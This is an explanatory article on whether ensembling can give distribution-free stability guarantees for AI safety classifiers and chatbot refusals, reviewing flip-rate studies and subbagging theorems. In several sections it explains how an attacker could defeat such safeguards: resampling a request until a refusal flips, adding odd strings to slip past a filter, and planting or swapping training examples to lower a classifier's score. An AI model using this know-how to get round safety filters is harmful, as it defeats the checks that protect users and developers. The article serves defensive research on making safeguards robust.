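# Can ensembling give distribution-free stability guarantees for safety-critical model decisions?

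## Yes-or-no safety decisions and the changes that can flip them

A safety classifier is a program that reads a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, and decides whether to let it through. Chatbots make similar decisions when they refuse to help. Either kind of decision can change when someone changes one word of the request, retrains the model without one of its training examples, or runs the system again. Ensembling combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model, into a single output, which tends to reduce such changes. Whether it can provably limit them for any data and any model is a harder question, and the answer depends largely on what exactly we want to keep from changing.

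Such decisions now determine whether some of the strongest models respond to ordinary users. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Requests that trigger these systems go to a less capable model. The company put this at less than 5% of sessions and warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

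### From a score to a decision

Most safety classifiers first produce a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the system leans towards refusing or towards the label "harmful". They then apply a rule that turns the score into a decision: refuse or comply, harmful or harmless.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard, an early and widely known safety classifier from Meta, by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a specialised data set) to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a token, meaning a word or piece of a word, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The probability of "unsafe" in the first position of the output can serve as the score.

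The rule is usually a threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) blocks a prompt if its harm probability is at or above the threshold and otherwise allows it. Raising the threshold to, say, 0.50 gives fewer false alarms but may let some harmful prompts through. One set-up in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) blocks every prompt with a harm probability of at least 0.5. Another passes prompts below 0.3, blocks those at 0.9 or above, and for those in between lets the model write a reply and then checks it. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), for prompts in Bangla, refuses when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends the prompt to review when the classifier's confidence in its label is too low, and allows the rest. It also has a stricter setting with a threshold of 0.35, which refuses a prompt scoring 0.40 that the ordinary setting would not refuse.

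A chatbot that refuses requests on its own has no visible threshold. We can still score it, for example by the share of runs in which it refuses a given request, but each reply is a random draw rather than a comparison with a cutoff. The decision also has to be inferred from the reply's text. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* uses a program that searches each reply for 14 typical refusal patterns.

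The running example is a harmful-request classifier that a developer fine-tunes on n = 10,000 labelled requests. The system refuses a request whenever its score exceeds 0.5. The dataset size is realistic, since Inan and colleagues used about 10,500 examples for fine-tuning, three quarters of their 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Suppose a request for help with building a weapon scores 0.93, and a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix scores 0.51. The system refuses both, but a drop of 0.01 in the score is enough to change its decision on the second. A flip is a different decision on the same request after a small change elsewhere.

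### What can change

The small change that a guarantee allows for has a technical name, perturbation, and it can enter in three places.

The change that flips a decision can come from the seed or the server. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices, such as the order of the training examples or the words that a chatbot samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports refusals that flip when only the seed changes. A provider's servers also process requests from several users in batches, and the composition of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic even when the seed is fixed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites this as a main reason why identical requests get different outputs, and notes that OpenAI warns its customers about such differences. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tests refusals for this effect.

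*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences hardly change token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly change those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A classifier like Llama Guard uses a token probability as its score, so the scores nearest to a threshold of 0.5 are also the ones that change most.

The prompt can change too. A user might make a typo or choose a synonym, or an attacker might add a string of odd characters to try to get past the filter. The training data can also change if someone removes one of the 10,000 labelled requests, corrects a label, or plants a misleading example before training. In that case, the user's prompt stays the same but goes to a different model.

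All of these changes can happen by accident or by design, and the value of a guarantee depends heavily on which. An attacker can try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works. An outsider usually cannot set the seed but can resend the request to get a new one. If a chatbot complies in 5% of independent runs, twenty attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one compliant answer.

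### What an ensemble can average over

A member of an ensemble is a model, or one run of a model, whose output the ensemble combines with others. Suppose five members give the request about cleaning products the scores 0.44, 0.58, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.45. Their average is 0.51, so the system refuses. If the system instead took a majority vote of the members' individual decisions, only two of the five would vote to refuse, and it would comply. A full specification of an ensemble therefore has to include how it combines its members' outputs.

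Ensembles already guard deployed models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one at Anthropic with two members. The first is a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the main model's internal activity while the model writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate fine-tuned language model also judges the exchange. The final score then gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second member 0.45. (The weights apply to logits, which are scores stretched onto a scale without limits.) In a month's trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a fine-tuned classifier make more independent errors than two fine-tuned classifiers do, so the combination lets fewer attacks through. That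 is a good reason to build an ensemble, but it doesn't guarantee stability, because averaging two members doesn't prevent both from shifting when one training example changes.

For stability it matters what differs between the members, because an ensemble can only average out what varies inside it.

The simplest choice is to repeat the same training, or the same run, with different seeds and average the scores. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the average of many independent runs will be close to a fixed value whatever the model is. But that value may depend on a single training example. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) point out in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that if every member of an ensemble trains on the full data set, the ensemble is only as stable to the removal of an example as the underlying training procedure.

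A second option is to vary the prompt. The system makes many copies of one request, deletes or rewords some words at random in each, runs the same model on all of them and combines the results. A word inserted by an attacker will be missing from some copies. This does not protect against a planted training example, because every copy goes through the same model.

The developer can also vary the training data by fine-tuning each member on a different part of it. One version, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 1996 "bagging", uses random subsamples. If each member trains on 5,000 of the 10,000 requests, any given request is absent from about half of the members, and removing it cannot change those members. Alternatively, the developer can split the data into disjoint shards and train one member on each, with one vote per member. If 25 members, each trained on a shard of 400 requests, vote 17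 to 8 for refusal, an attacker would have to change five votes to bring the refusals below a majority. An altered training example sits in one shard, so it can change at most one vote. Altering any four examples therefore cannot flip the decision, provided that the other examples stay in their shards and each member trains with a fixed seed. However, each member learns from only 400 requests. Neither version helps against an edited prompt, because every member receives the same edited text.

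### What "distribution-free" removes, and what it leaves open

The shard argument used no facts about the requests, the labels or the language model, which is roughly what "distribution-free" means here. In *Algorithmic stability for regression & classification*, Barber, Soloff and Willett describe the weaker and more common sense of the term, in which the data points are independent draws from the same source, but the source can be anything. Data for a safety classifier may well not meet even that condition. Red-teamers (people whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses) write requests that each build on the last, and the requests that arrive after deployment come from other people with other aims.

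The most important results in this field drop the condition altogether and hold for every data set and every base model, however erratic. The theorem of Soloff and colleagues has one main requirement on the model, that its outputs stay within a bounded range. A score from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement, but a raw logit may not. The theorem holds for any test input, including a prompt that an attacker wrote. However, it compares two models on the same prompt, one trained with some example and one trained without it, so it does not guarantee protection against attacks that change the prompt.

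The guarantee needs to be this general because it is hard to check whether an ordinary training procedure is stable. Barber and colleagues report that testing for stability is close to hopeless if one can learn about the procedure only by running it. To certify that it is stable on data sets of size n, a tester needs far more than n data points or has to search exhaustively through the possible data. For the running example, this means many more than 10,000 labelled requests, and a developer who had them would presumably train on them. Large neural networks are also too complicated for anyone to derive their stability from theory. The remaining option is to build a procedure that is stable by construction, and ensembling is the main candidate.

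A guarantee without assumptions about the data or model must still specify, among other things, whether the change is random or adversarial. Suppose a guarantee allows 1% of 10,000 training examples to have a large effect on the score. Removing one example at random has at most a 1% chance of hitting an influential one, which may be good enough. But an attacker who knows the data will choose an influential example to remove.

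Another question is whether the guarantee protects the score or the decision that users receive. If it only limits the shift in the score to 0.02, the decision on the cleaning-products request at 0.51 can still flip, though the one on the weapon request at 0.93 can't. In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025) stress that an arbitrarily small change in the scores can completely change the label.

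### Stable and wrong

A system that refuses every request or refuses none is perfectly stable. Soloff and colleagues similarly note that a classifier allowed to return several labels at once is trivially stable, but useless, if it always returns all of them.

Anthropic came fairly close to the first extreme in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that frustrating legitimate users was the lesser harm (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A classifier that broad probably gives very stable answers to everyday health questions, since most of them lie well inside the blocked region, but those answers are wrong. By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data, and biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. A useful guarantee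 should limit the effect of one or a few examples without hindering corrections like this one, which are meant to change many decisions.

A stable ensemble can also make errors in the other direction, so its accuracy needs separate evidence. If every member gives a harmful request a score of about 0.1, the average is about 0.1, and a proof that no single training example can move that average far means the mistake will persist.

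We therefore need evidence on which kinds of averaging provably keep a refusal from flipping when we assume nothing about the data or the model, which changes they protect against, and whether the system can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

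## How often refusals change when only the seed or the server changes

The simplest way to test whether a refusal is stable is to send the same request again. For *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, revised October 2026), Erik Larsen did this with 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training): Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

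Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across their 20 replies. A deployed chatbot usually runs at one temperature, so the results at a fixed temperature are more relevant. When only the seed changed, the label changed for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests at temperature 1 and for 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0.

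### How much of this is noise in the labels

At temperature 0 the seed doesn't affect which tokens the model chooses, so something else must cause the changes between seeds, probably in part the server's arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B wrote identical replies under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

The judge also contributes, because its labels were partly random. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5's five replies at temperature 0 were identical, but the judge still gave nine of these requests mixed labels. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, its noise would affect about 51 of the 876, compared with 81 flips in total. We don't know that it was, and for Llama the same check found only one such case in 643. A cleaner design would measure the judge's noise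 first, as Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* for models that judge the safety of AI agents. They ran each judge three times on identical input and subtracted how often it disagreed with itself from the rate of changes they observed after rewording its instructions.

Using three labels also inflates the flip rate, since a shift from refusal to partial help is not always a change of decision. When Larsen counted partial help as compliance, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting it as refusal lowered the rate to 11.4%. The two lower figures are a better guide for a system that either refuses or complies.

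The instability also varies widely by topic. Larsen examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely and called a request unstable if fewer than 80% of its replies shared the most common label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. So the model's replies vary most where it is least clear that it should refuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker can still exploit the requests where the replies do vary. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully, and for the median combination among those 454, an attacker could expect to succeed in two attempts.

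Larsen worked alone, tested only small models and did not have humans check the labels. Switching the judge to Llama 3.1 70B also raised the measured flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 27% to 32%. The exact percentages therefore look less reliable than the general finding that a sizeable minority of refusals depend on the seed, which looks solid.

### Changing only the server's load

The number of requests a server processes together in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sahil Kadadekar tested whether this affects refusals. The models ran at temperature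 0 and received the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32. Some prompts tested safety behaviour and others tested ordinary knowledge and reasoning, so that any general instability in the outputs would show up in both groups.

In the first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The rest were errors in the automatic scoring, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change of decision. This correction, which relies on a single reviewer, puts the overall rate at about 0.16%. In an extension to 15 models, the gap between safety and capability labels nearly disappeared (a ratio of 0.94). The rate varied from 0% to 2.39% between models. Models whose text changed more often also had higher flip rates (a correlation of 0.91),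 while the type of safety training had no detectable effect.

It is less clear whether these flips make models more or less safe. In the 15-model extension, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. In a separate experiment that varied which other requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction. That experiment found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

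Kadadekar traced the flips to batching by rerunning 55 prompts that had seemed to flip, first with the standard server software and then in a "batch-invariant" mode, which keeps the arithmetic the same whatever else is in the batch. There were 22 flips in standard mode and none in batch-invariant mode. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, on a task unrelated to refusals. With eight programs sending requests at once, the label varied on 5 of 70 prompts in standard mode and on none in batch-invariant mode, which took 18% longer. Developers who run their own servers can therefore remove this source of flips with far less computation than running the model several times and averaging. This depends on the model, though, as Qwen3.8-27B could not run in batch-invariant mode.

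### Larger models

Outside developers have less control over the large commercial models and have to accept the randomness the provider has chosen. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reject requests to run at temperature 0. Claude Opus 5 rejects all temperature settings, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026).

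The broadest recent measurement on such models is a by-product of a study of persuasion, Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts once to each of six commercial models at the providers' default settings. When a model refused a prompt outside the clearly harmful set, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. Among the repeated prompts with enough clear labels, the four new replies included both refusals and non-refusals for 10.1% with Claude Opus 5, 15.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9% with GPT-5.6 sol. For each of the three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was between 9% and 11%.

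These numbers are rough estimates. Jordan's two judges tended to disagree on borderline replies, and other reasonable ways of handling their disagreements give GPT-5.6 sol a figure anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%. Jordan therefore treats the figures as orders of magnitude and does not rank the models. Four repeats also miss a lot of mild instability. For example, a prompt that a model refuses 95% of the time has only about a 19% chance of producing a mix of refusals and non-refusals. The repeats cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves, so they don't measure the stability of the separate classifier that stopped requests and accounted for about half of Opus 5's refusals in the first round.

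The other evidence on larger models is thinner but points the same way. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 Chat to score one pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. The model refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, and it also refused only some of the time at temperature 0. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran about 225 prompts up to 100 times each on GPT-4o and three smaller models. With every setting held constant, the models refused some prompts in some runs and complied in others, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 runs. So small size alone doesn't explain Larsen's result, though nobody has repeated Larsen's design on the strongest current models.

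An average refusal rate can stay steady while many individual refusals change, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected replies from 13 models twice, and their refusal rates on the 138 prompts used in both rounds changed by only about three percentage points on average. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, which changed by 0.01 to 0.06 when they repeated a test.

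### What a vote over seeds can fix

Larsen recommends ensemble voting for high-stakes decisions. Without voting, if each run independently refuses a given request with probability *r*, the probability that one of two runs refuses and the other complies is 2*r*(1 − *r*). For *r* = 0.8, this is 32%.

Now suppose the system runs the model *N* times, where *N* is odd, and follows the majority. The majority refuses if at least (*N* + 1)/2 of the runs refuse. This has probability

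*R* = Σ C(*N*, *k*) · *r*ᵏ · (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *N*. Two separate majorities then disagree with probability 2*R*(1 − *R*). With 11 votes and *r* = 0.8, *R* is about 0.988 and the disagreement falls from 32% to 2.3%. With *r* = 0.55, *R* is only about 0.633, and the disagreement barely moves, from 49.5% to about 46%.

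| Chance that one run refuses | Two single runs disagree | Two 3-vote majorities disagree | Two 11-vote majorities disagree | Two 101-vote majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 19% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.65 | 45.5% | 40% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.55 | 49.5% | 49% | 46% | 26% |

This calculation is distribution-free in the sense that it requires no assumptions about the model or its training data, only that the runs are independent and share the same *r*. It also applies when a developer retrains a classifier with new seeds, with *r* as the chance that a newly trained classifier refuses the request.

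How much voting helps depends on *r*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, limits the probability that the vote goes against the model's more likely answer to at most exp(−2*N*(*r* − ½)²). This bound shrinks quickly as *N* grows if *r* is far from one half, but hardly at all if *r* is close to it. A request with *r* = 0.55 needs about 500 votes to reach the 2.3% flip rate that 11 votes achieve at *r* = 0.8, and one with *r* = 0.51 needs nearly 13,000. At exactly 0.5, no number of votes helps. For any *N*, there can be requests on which two majorities disagree almost half the time, so voting over seeds cannot give one bound on flips that covers every request.

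Larsen's data fit this pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single reply matched the majority label of all five seeds for 90.3% of requests, and a vote of three matched it for 94.8%. Even that comparison overstates the gain from voting, because the three replies were among the five. Larsen also found that for 7.9% of requests, the most common label covered only 40% to 60% of the replies. A vote of 11 would probably leave many of those requests unstable.

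One option is to let the system return no decision. *BARS* (2026) describes a method for majority votes in general that keeps sampling until the evidence is sufficient, and reports failure if the available budget is too small to settle the question. A safety system could send such requests to a human reviewer. Borderline requests would still be unstable, but the system would not present a near coin toss as a decision.

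### A vote follows the model's own leaning

Voting can greatly reduce the chance that an attacker succeeds by resending a request. For the chatbot that complies in 5% of runs, taking a fresh vote of 11 runs on each attempt cuts the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts from about 64% to about 0.01%. At a 20% compliance rate, that chance falls from about 99% to 21%.

But these gains come from amplifying whatever the model already tends to do. If it refuses a harmful request in only 20% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs complies 98.8% of the time. Voting then makes the system much more stable but also less safe, since a single run would comply only 80% of the time.

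Results from other tasks show that voting can make correct answers less likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gave 198 graduate-level science questions to two small models and compared single answers with votes over 64 answers. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, even though average accuracy rose slightly for both. But on the safety questions in *SafeLawBench* (2025), voting improved average accuracy for 18 of 20 models. Models whose answers hardly varied gained almost nothing, and one with low accuracy and highly variable answers got slightly worse. Voting is therefore more attractive for a model that usually makes the right decision.

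Runs can also fail to be independent. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* also tested Google's hosted Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on any one day. The next day, the label changed for one or two prompts, depending on the route to the model, although the model's name had not changed. For those prompts, a vote within either day would have been unanimous, but the two days' votes would have given different labels. The same limit applies when someone edits the prompt or the training data, because *r* can change by any amount and averaging over more seeds only measures the new value more precisely.

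## What is proved about averaging models trained on subsamples

Subbagging trains each member on *m* of the *n* examples, drawn at random without replacement, and averages the members' scores. A single well-chosen example can still change the average a lot, but only a few examples can do so for any given request.

### Changes that some members never see

The strictest standard is uniform stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a training procedure uniformly stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the model's loss (its error on a test input) by at most a fixed amount, whatever the input. They used this property to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. We can apply the same standard to a safety classifier's score. If the limit were 0.02, deleting any one of the 10,000 labelled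 requests would change the score of any request by at most 0.02.

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that several older methods meet this standard, because a built-in penalty keeps their models from fitting any one example too closely. Large neural networks are too complicated for such a proof. Subbagging, however, has a limit that holds for any model and depends only on the inclusion probability *p* = *m*/*n*, the chance that a given example is in a member's subsample.

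The key step appears in a proof by Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*. If a member's subsample does not contain an example, then removing the example leaves that member's training data as it was, so its score stays the same. Let *a* be the average score of the members that trained on the example and *b* the average score of those that did not. With enough members, the ensemble's score is

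*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*.

Now the developer removes the example and draws new subsamples of the same size from the rest. These are exactly the subsamples that left the example out before, so the new score is *b*. The score shifts by *p*(*a* − *b*), which is at most *p* because *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1.

In the running example, members that train on 100 of the 10,000 requests give *p* = 0.01, and no single removal can move any score by more than 0.01. Members that train on 5,000 requests give *p* = 0.5, so the general bound is only 0.5, but a tighter bound holds for scores near 0 or 1. For example, the weapon request has a score of 0.93. The half of the members that trained on the removed example can contribute at most 0.5 to that score, so the other half must average at least 0.86. No single removal can therefore lower the score by more than 0.07.

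A planted example is more dangerous than a removed one. If an attacker adds an example before training, about half the members train on it, and in the worst case all those members give the weapon request a score of 0. The ensemble's score then falls from 0.93 to about 0.465, which is below the threshold.

Averaging over seeds alone gives *p* = 1, so the limit on the shift is 1, the largest shift possible. A better proof could not lower this limit, because a training procedure could produce a classifier that refuses everything if one particular example is in the data and allows everything if it is not. Removing that example would change the classifiers from every seed in the same way, so averaging them would not reduce the shift.

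Fixed prompt templates have the same problem. A developer might place each request inside five different instructions, such as "Is this request harmful?" and "Would a careful moderator block this?", and average the five scores. Averaging can reduce the effect of any one instruction's wording, but an extra word in the request still appears in all five prompts, and an altered training example still changes the one model that produces all five scores.

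Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, turned this observation into a general theorem that covers any way of randomising a model's input and any change to that input. The strength of the stability guarantee depends on how well the ensemble's randomness masks the change. For example, random noise added to numerical data can mask errors in a few randomly chosen entries if the errors are not too large compared with the noise. They have not yet worked out what the theorem guarantees when the starting point of training changes, which is one of the things a seed controls.

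### A classifier that memorises its data

The limit *p* is the best possible for a guarantee that covers every example and every model. Soloff and colleagues prove this with a training procedure that only memorises. Its classifier gives a score of 1 to any request in its training data and 0 to any other.

When a request appears exactly once among the 10,000, the members that trained on it score it 1 and the rest score it 0, so the ensemble's score is *p*. If the developer removes the request from the training data, the score drops by exactly *p*, to 0, so no smaller limit can hold for every base model.

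Nobody would deploy a classifier like this, though a fine-tuned model might behave a little like it on unusual requests that it has memorised. Either way, a guarantee without assumptions about the model has to cover models that memorise.

A strict worst-case limit therefore requires small subsamples. Keeping every possible shift below 0.05 limits each member to training on 500 of the 10,000 requests, and keeping it below 0.01 limits each member to 100. Soloff and colleagues note that this led some earlier researchers to recommend subsampling a smaller fraction of the data as the data set grows. Members trained on so little data are likely to be less accurate.

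With the memoriser, only one training example had a large effect on the score for that request. Removing any of the other 9,999 would have changed the score by about 0.00005. A guarantee that allows a few examples to have a large effect might be much stronger for all the others.

### Why only a few examples can matter much

Average-case stability is such a guarantee. It means that for every data set and every test input, removing one example shifts the score by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the examples. Soloff and colleagues proved that subbagging gives any base model this property whenever

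δε² ≥ *p* / (4(*n* − 1)(1 − *p*)).

The proof uses variance, which measures how widely a number spreads around its average, and covariance, which measures how much two numbers vary together. The version below works with squared shifts, as in the appendix to Soloff and colleagues' paper.

For fixed training data and a fixed request, let *Y* be the score that an ensemble member trained on a random subsample gives to the request. If training is also random, *Y* is that score averaged over seeds. The ensemble's score is the average of *Y* over all subsamples. For each training example *i*, let *I*ᵢ be 1 if the subsample contains the example and 0 otherwise. Then *I*ᵢ has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*).

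**Step 1: write each shift as a covariance.** Removing example *i* shifts the ensemble's score by *d*ᵢ = *p*(*a* − *b*), as before. The covariance of *Y* and *I*ᵢ works out as *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). Therefore

*d*ᵢ = Cov(*Y*, *I*ᵢ) / (1 − *p*).

An example can have a large effect only if the members' scores vary strongly with its presence.

**Step 2: add up the squared shifts.** Multiplying both sides by *d*ᵢ and summing over all examples gives

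Σ *d*ᵢ² = Cov(*Y*, Σ *d*ᵢ*I*ᵢ) / (1 − *p*).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the square root of the product of the two variances. The variance of Σ *d*ᵢ*I*ᵢ is easy to control because the presence of one example has almost no bearing on the presence of another. There is only a slight negative correlation, since each subsample has exactly *m* places to fill. As a result, this variance is at most *p*(1 − *p*) · *n*/(*n* − 1) · Σ *d*ᵢ². Substituting that, squaring both sides and dividing by Σ *d*ᵢ² leaves

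Σ *d*ᵢ² ≤ Var(*Y*) · *n*/(*n* − 1) · *p*/(1 − *p*).

**Step 3: limit the variance.** Each member's score is between 0 and 1, so the variance of the scores is at most 1/4, which occurs when half of the members score 0 and half score 1. The squared shifts of all *n* examples therefore add up to at most *n*/(*n* − 1) · *p*/(4(1 − *p*)).

**Step 4 (counting the large shifts).** If *K* examples each shift the score by more than ε, their squared shifts sum to more than *K*ε². Comparing this with the total from step 3 and dividing by *n* gives the condition in the theorem.

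The members' disagreement about a request is limited, and the amounts explained by the presence of each training example can't add up to more than the total. If the presence of one example explains all of the disagreement, the other examples explain none of it.

With *m* = *n*/2, the fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 1 and the squared shifts add up to at most about 0.25. In the running example, at most 100 of the 10,000 labelled requests can therefore shift a given score by more than 0.05, at most 4 by more than 0.25, and at most one by 0.5. The memoriser is an instance of the last case, since a single example accounts for nearly the whole total. If all 10,000 examples had equal influence, each could shift the score by only 0.005.

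These counts hardly depend on *n*. With a million labelled requests and members trained on 500,000 each, about 100 examples could still shift the score by more than 0.05, but they would be 0.01% of the data instead of 1%.

The covariances make the theorem strong. Barber and Samworth calculated the limit that follows from considering only how much removing an example changes the distribution of the subsamples. That limit on the average squared shift is *p*², which is 0.25 when *m* = *n*/2, however much data there is. The theorem's limit for 10,000 examples is about 0.000025, ten thousand times smaller.

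For most requests, even fewer examples should be able to shift the score, because the variance of 1/4 in step 3 describes members in total disagreement. Soloff and colleagues also prove a version that uses the members' actual variance. If the members' scores for a request have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.01, and at most 4 examples can shift the ensemble's score by more than 0.05, down from 100. A developer can estimate this spread from the members without retraining anything. This version also applies to raw logits, which have no fixed range, although the limit then grows with their spread.

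### How close the theorem is to the best possible

Soloff and colleagues use a second artificial procedure to show that no better proof could bring the 100 down to 10. This procedure counts instead of memorising. In the running example, suppose that 63 of the 10,000 requests are marked. The procedure returns a score of 1 if a subsample contains at least 32 of the marked requests and 0 otherwise. About half of the members score 1, so the ensemble's score is about 0.50. If the developer removes any one of the 63, fewer members score 1 and the ensemble's score falls to just under 0.45.

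So the largest number of examples that can shift a score by more than 0.05 is between 63 and 100. More generally, Soloff and colleagues show that relaxing the condition on δε² by more than a factor of about three requires assumptions about the model. Their counting rule is also more realistic than the memoriser, since a classifier could plausibly judge a rare type of request by whether most of its few relevant training examples are labelled "harmful".

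### What an attacker is allowed to choose

The theorem covers requests written by an attacker because the proof fixes the request at the start and assumes nothing about where it came from. But the attacker has to choose the request without knowing which example the developer will remove. If the classifier is the memoriser and an attacker learns that the developer has just deleted a certain labelled request, the attacker can submit that request, and its score will have dropped from 0.5 to 0. Soloff and colleagues point out that for the memoriser this works with every one of the *n* examples. Each request has only a few influential examples, but these differ between requests, and every example may be influential for at least one.

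If an attacker picks the training example, they may pick one of the 100 influential ones, so only the worst-case limit *p* still holds. When *m* = *n*/2, *p* is 0.5.

Accidental changes fit the theorem much better, although they are rarely quite random either. A reviewer who cleans up the data will probably delete strange examples, which may well be the influential ones. If they are, the 1% chance of deleting one of the 100 grows in proportion to how much more likely their deletion becomes. The chance is at most 10% if no example is more than ten times as likely to be deleted as under a uniform draw.

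Changes to the prompt remain outside the theorem, whoever makes them.

### How many examples each member should get

Smaller subsamples improve both guarantees. The table shows the limits for *n* = 10,000. Its last column gives the root mean square of the shifts, a rough measure of the typical shift.

| Examples per member | Largest shift from any one example | Examples that can shift the score by more than 0.05 | Typical shift, at most |
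|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | none | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 11 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 9,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 0.015 |
| 9,900 | 0.99 | about 9,900 | 0.05 |

Setting *m* = *n*/2 looks like a sensible compromise for a developer who worries mainly about accidents, because the typical shift is tiny and each member is still trained on half of the data. Protecting against planted examples requires a setting closer to the first row, where each member is trained on only 1% of the data.

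Leaving out only a small part of the data, as in the last row, can still work when the data set is very large. Soloff and colleagues show that the average-case guarantee improves with *n* even if each subsample leaves out only about the square root of *n* examples. With 100 million examples, each member could train on all but 10,000 of them, and at most 1% of the examples could shift the score by more than 0.05, the same percentage as in the running example with half of the data.

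Breiman's original bagging draws *n* examples with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each example has a probability of about 0.632 of appearing in a given subsample. The theorem also covers this variant, and in the running example it allows about 170 influential examples instead of 100.

Developers may also want to favour some examples, such as by including the few labelled requests about biological weapons in most subsamples so that most members learn from them. Soloff and colleagues assume that all examples have the same inclusion probability *p*, but Barber and Samworth let *p* differ between examples. Their limit contains the factor 1/(1 − *p*) for each example, so it becomes very loose for an example that nearly all members see, and an example in every subsample has no guarantee. The developer would therefore weaken or lose the guarantee for the requests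 where a flip could do the most harm.

### Replacing an example, or removing several

Correcting a label replaces one example with another, which is equivalent to a removal followed by an addition. Bousquet and Elisseeff used this to show that, under uniform stability, the worst-case effect of a replacement is at most twice that of a removal. For subbagging, the worst-case limit is *p* in both cases, because the models trained without the old example are also trained without the new one.

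Soloff and colleagues prove that the average-case bound also at most doubles, but they assume here that the old and new examples are independent draws from the same source. The assumption matters because an attacker can write a replacement that is influential whichever example it replaces. With the memoriser, an attacker could swap any training example for a copy of the target request and raise that request's score from 0 to *p* every time.

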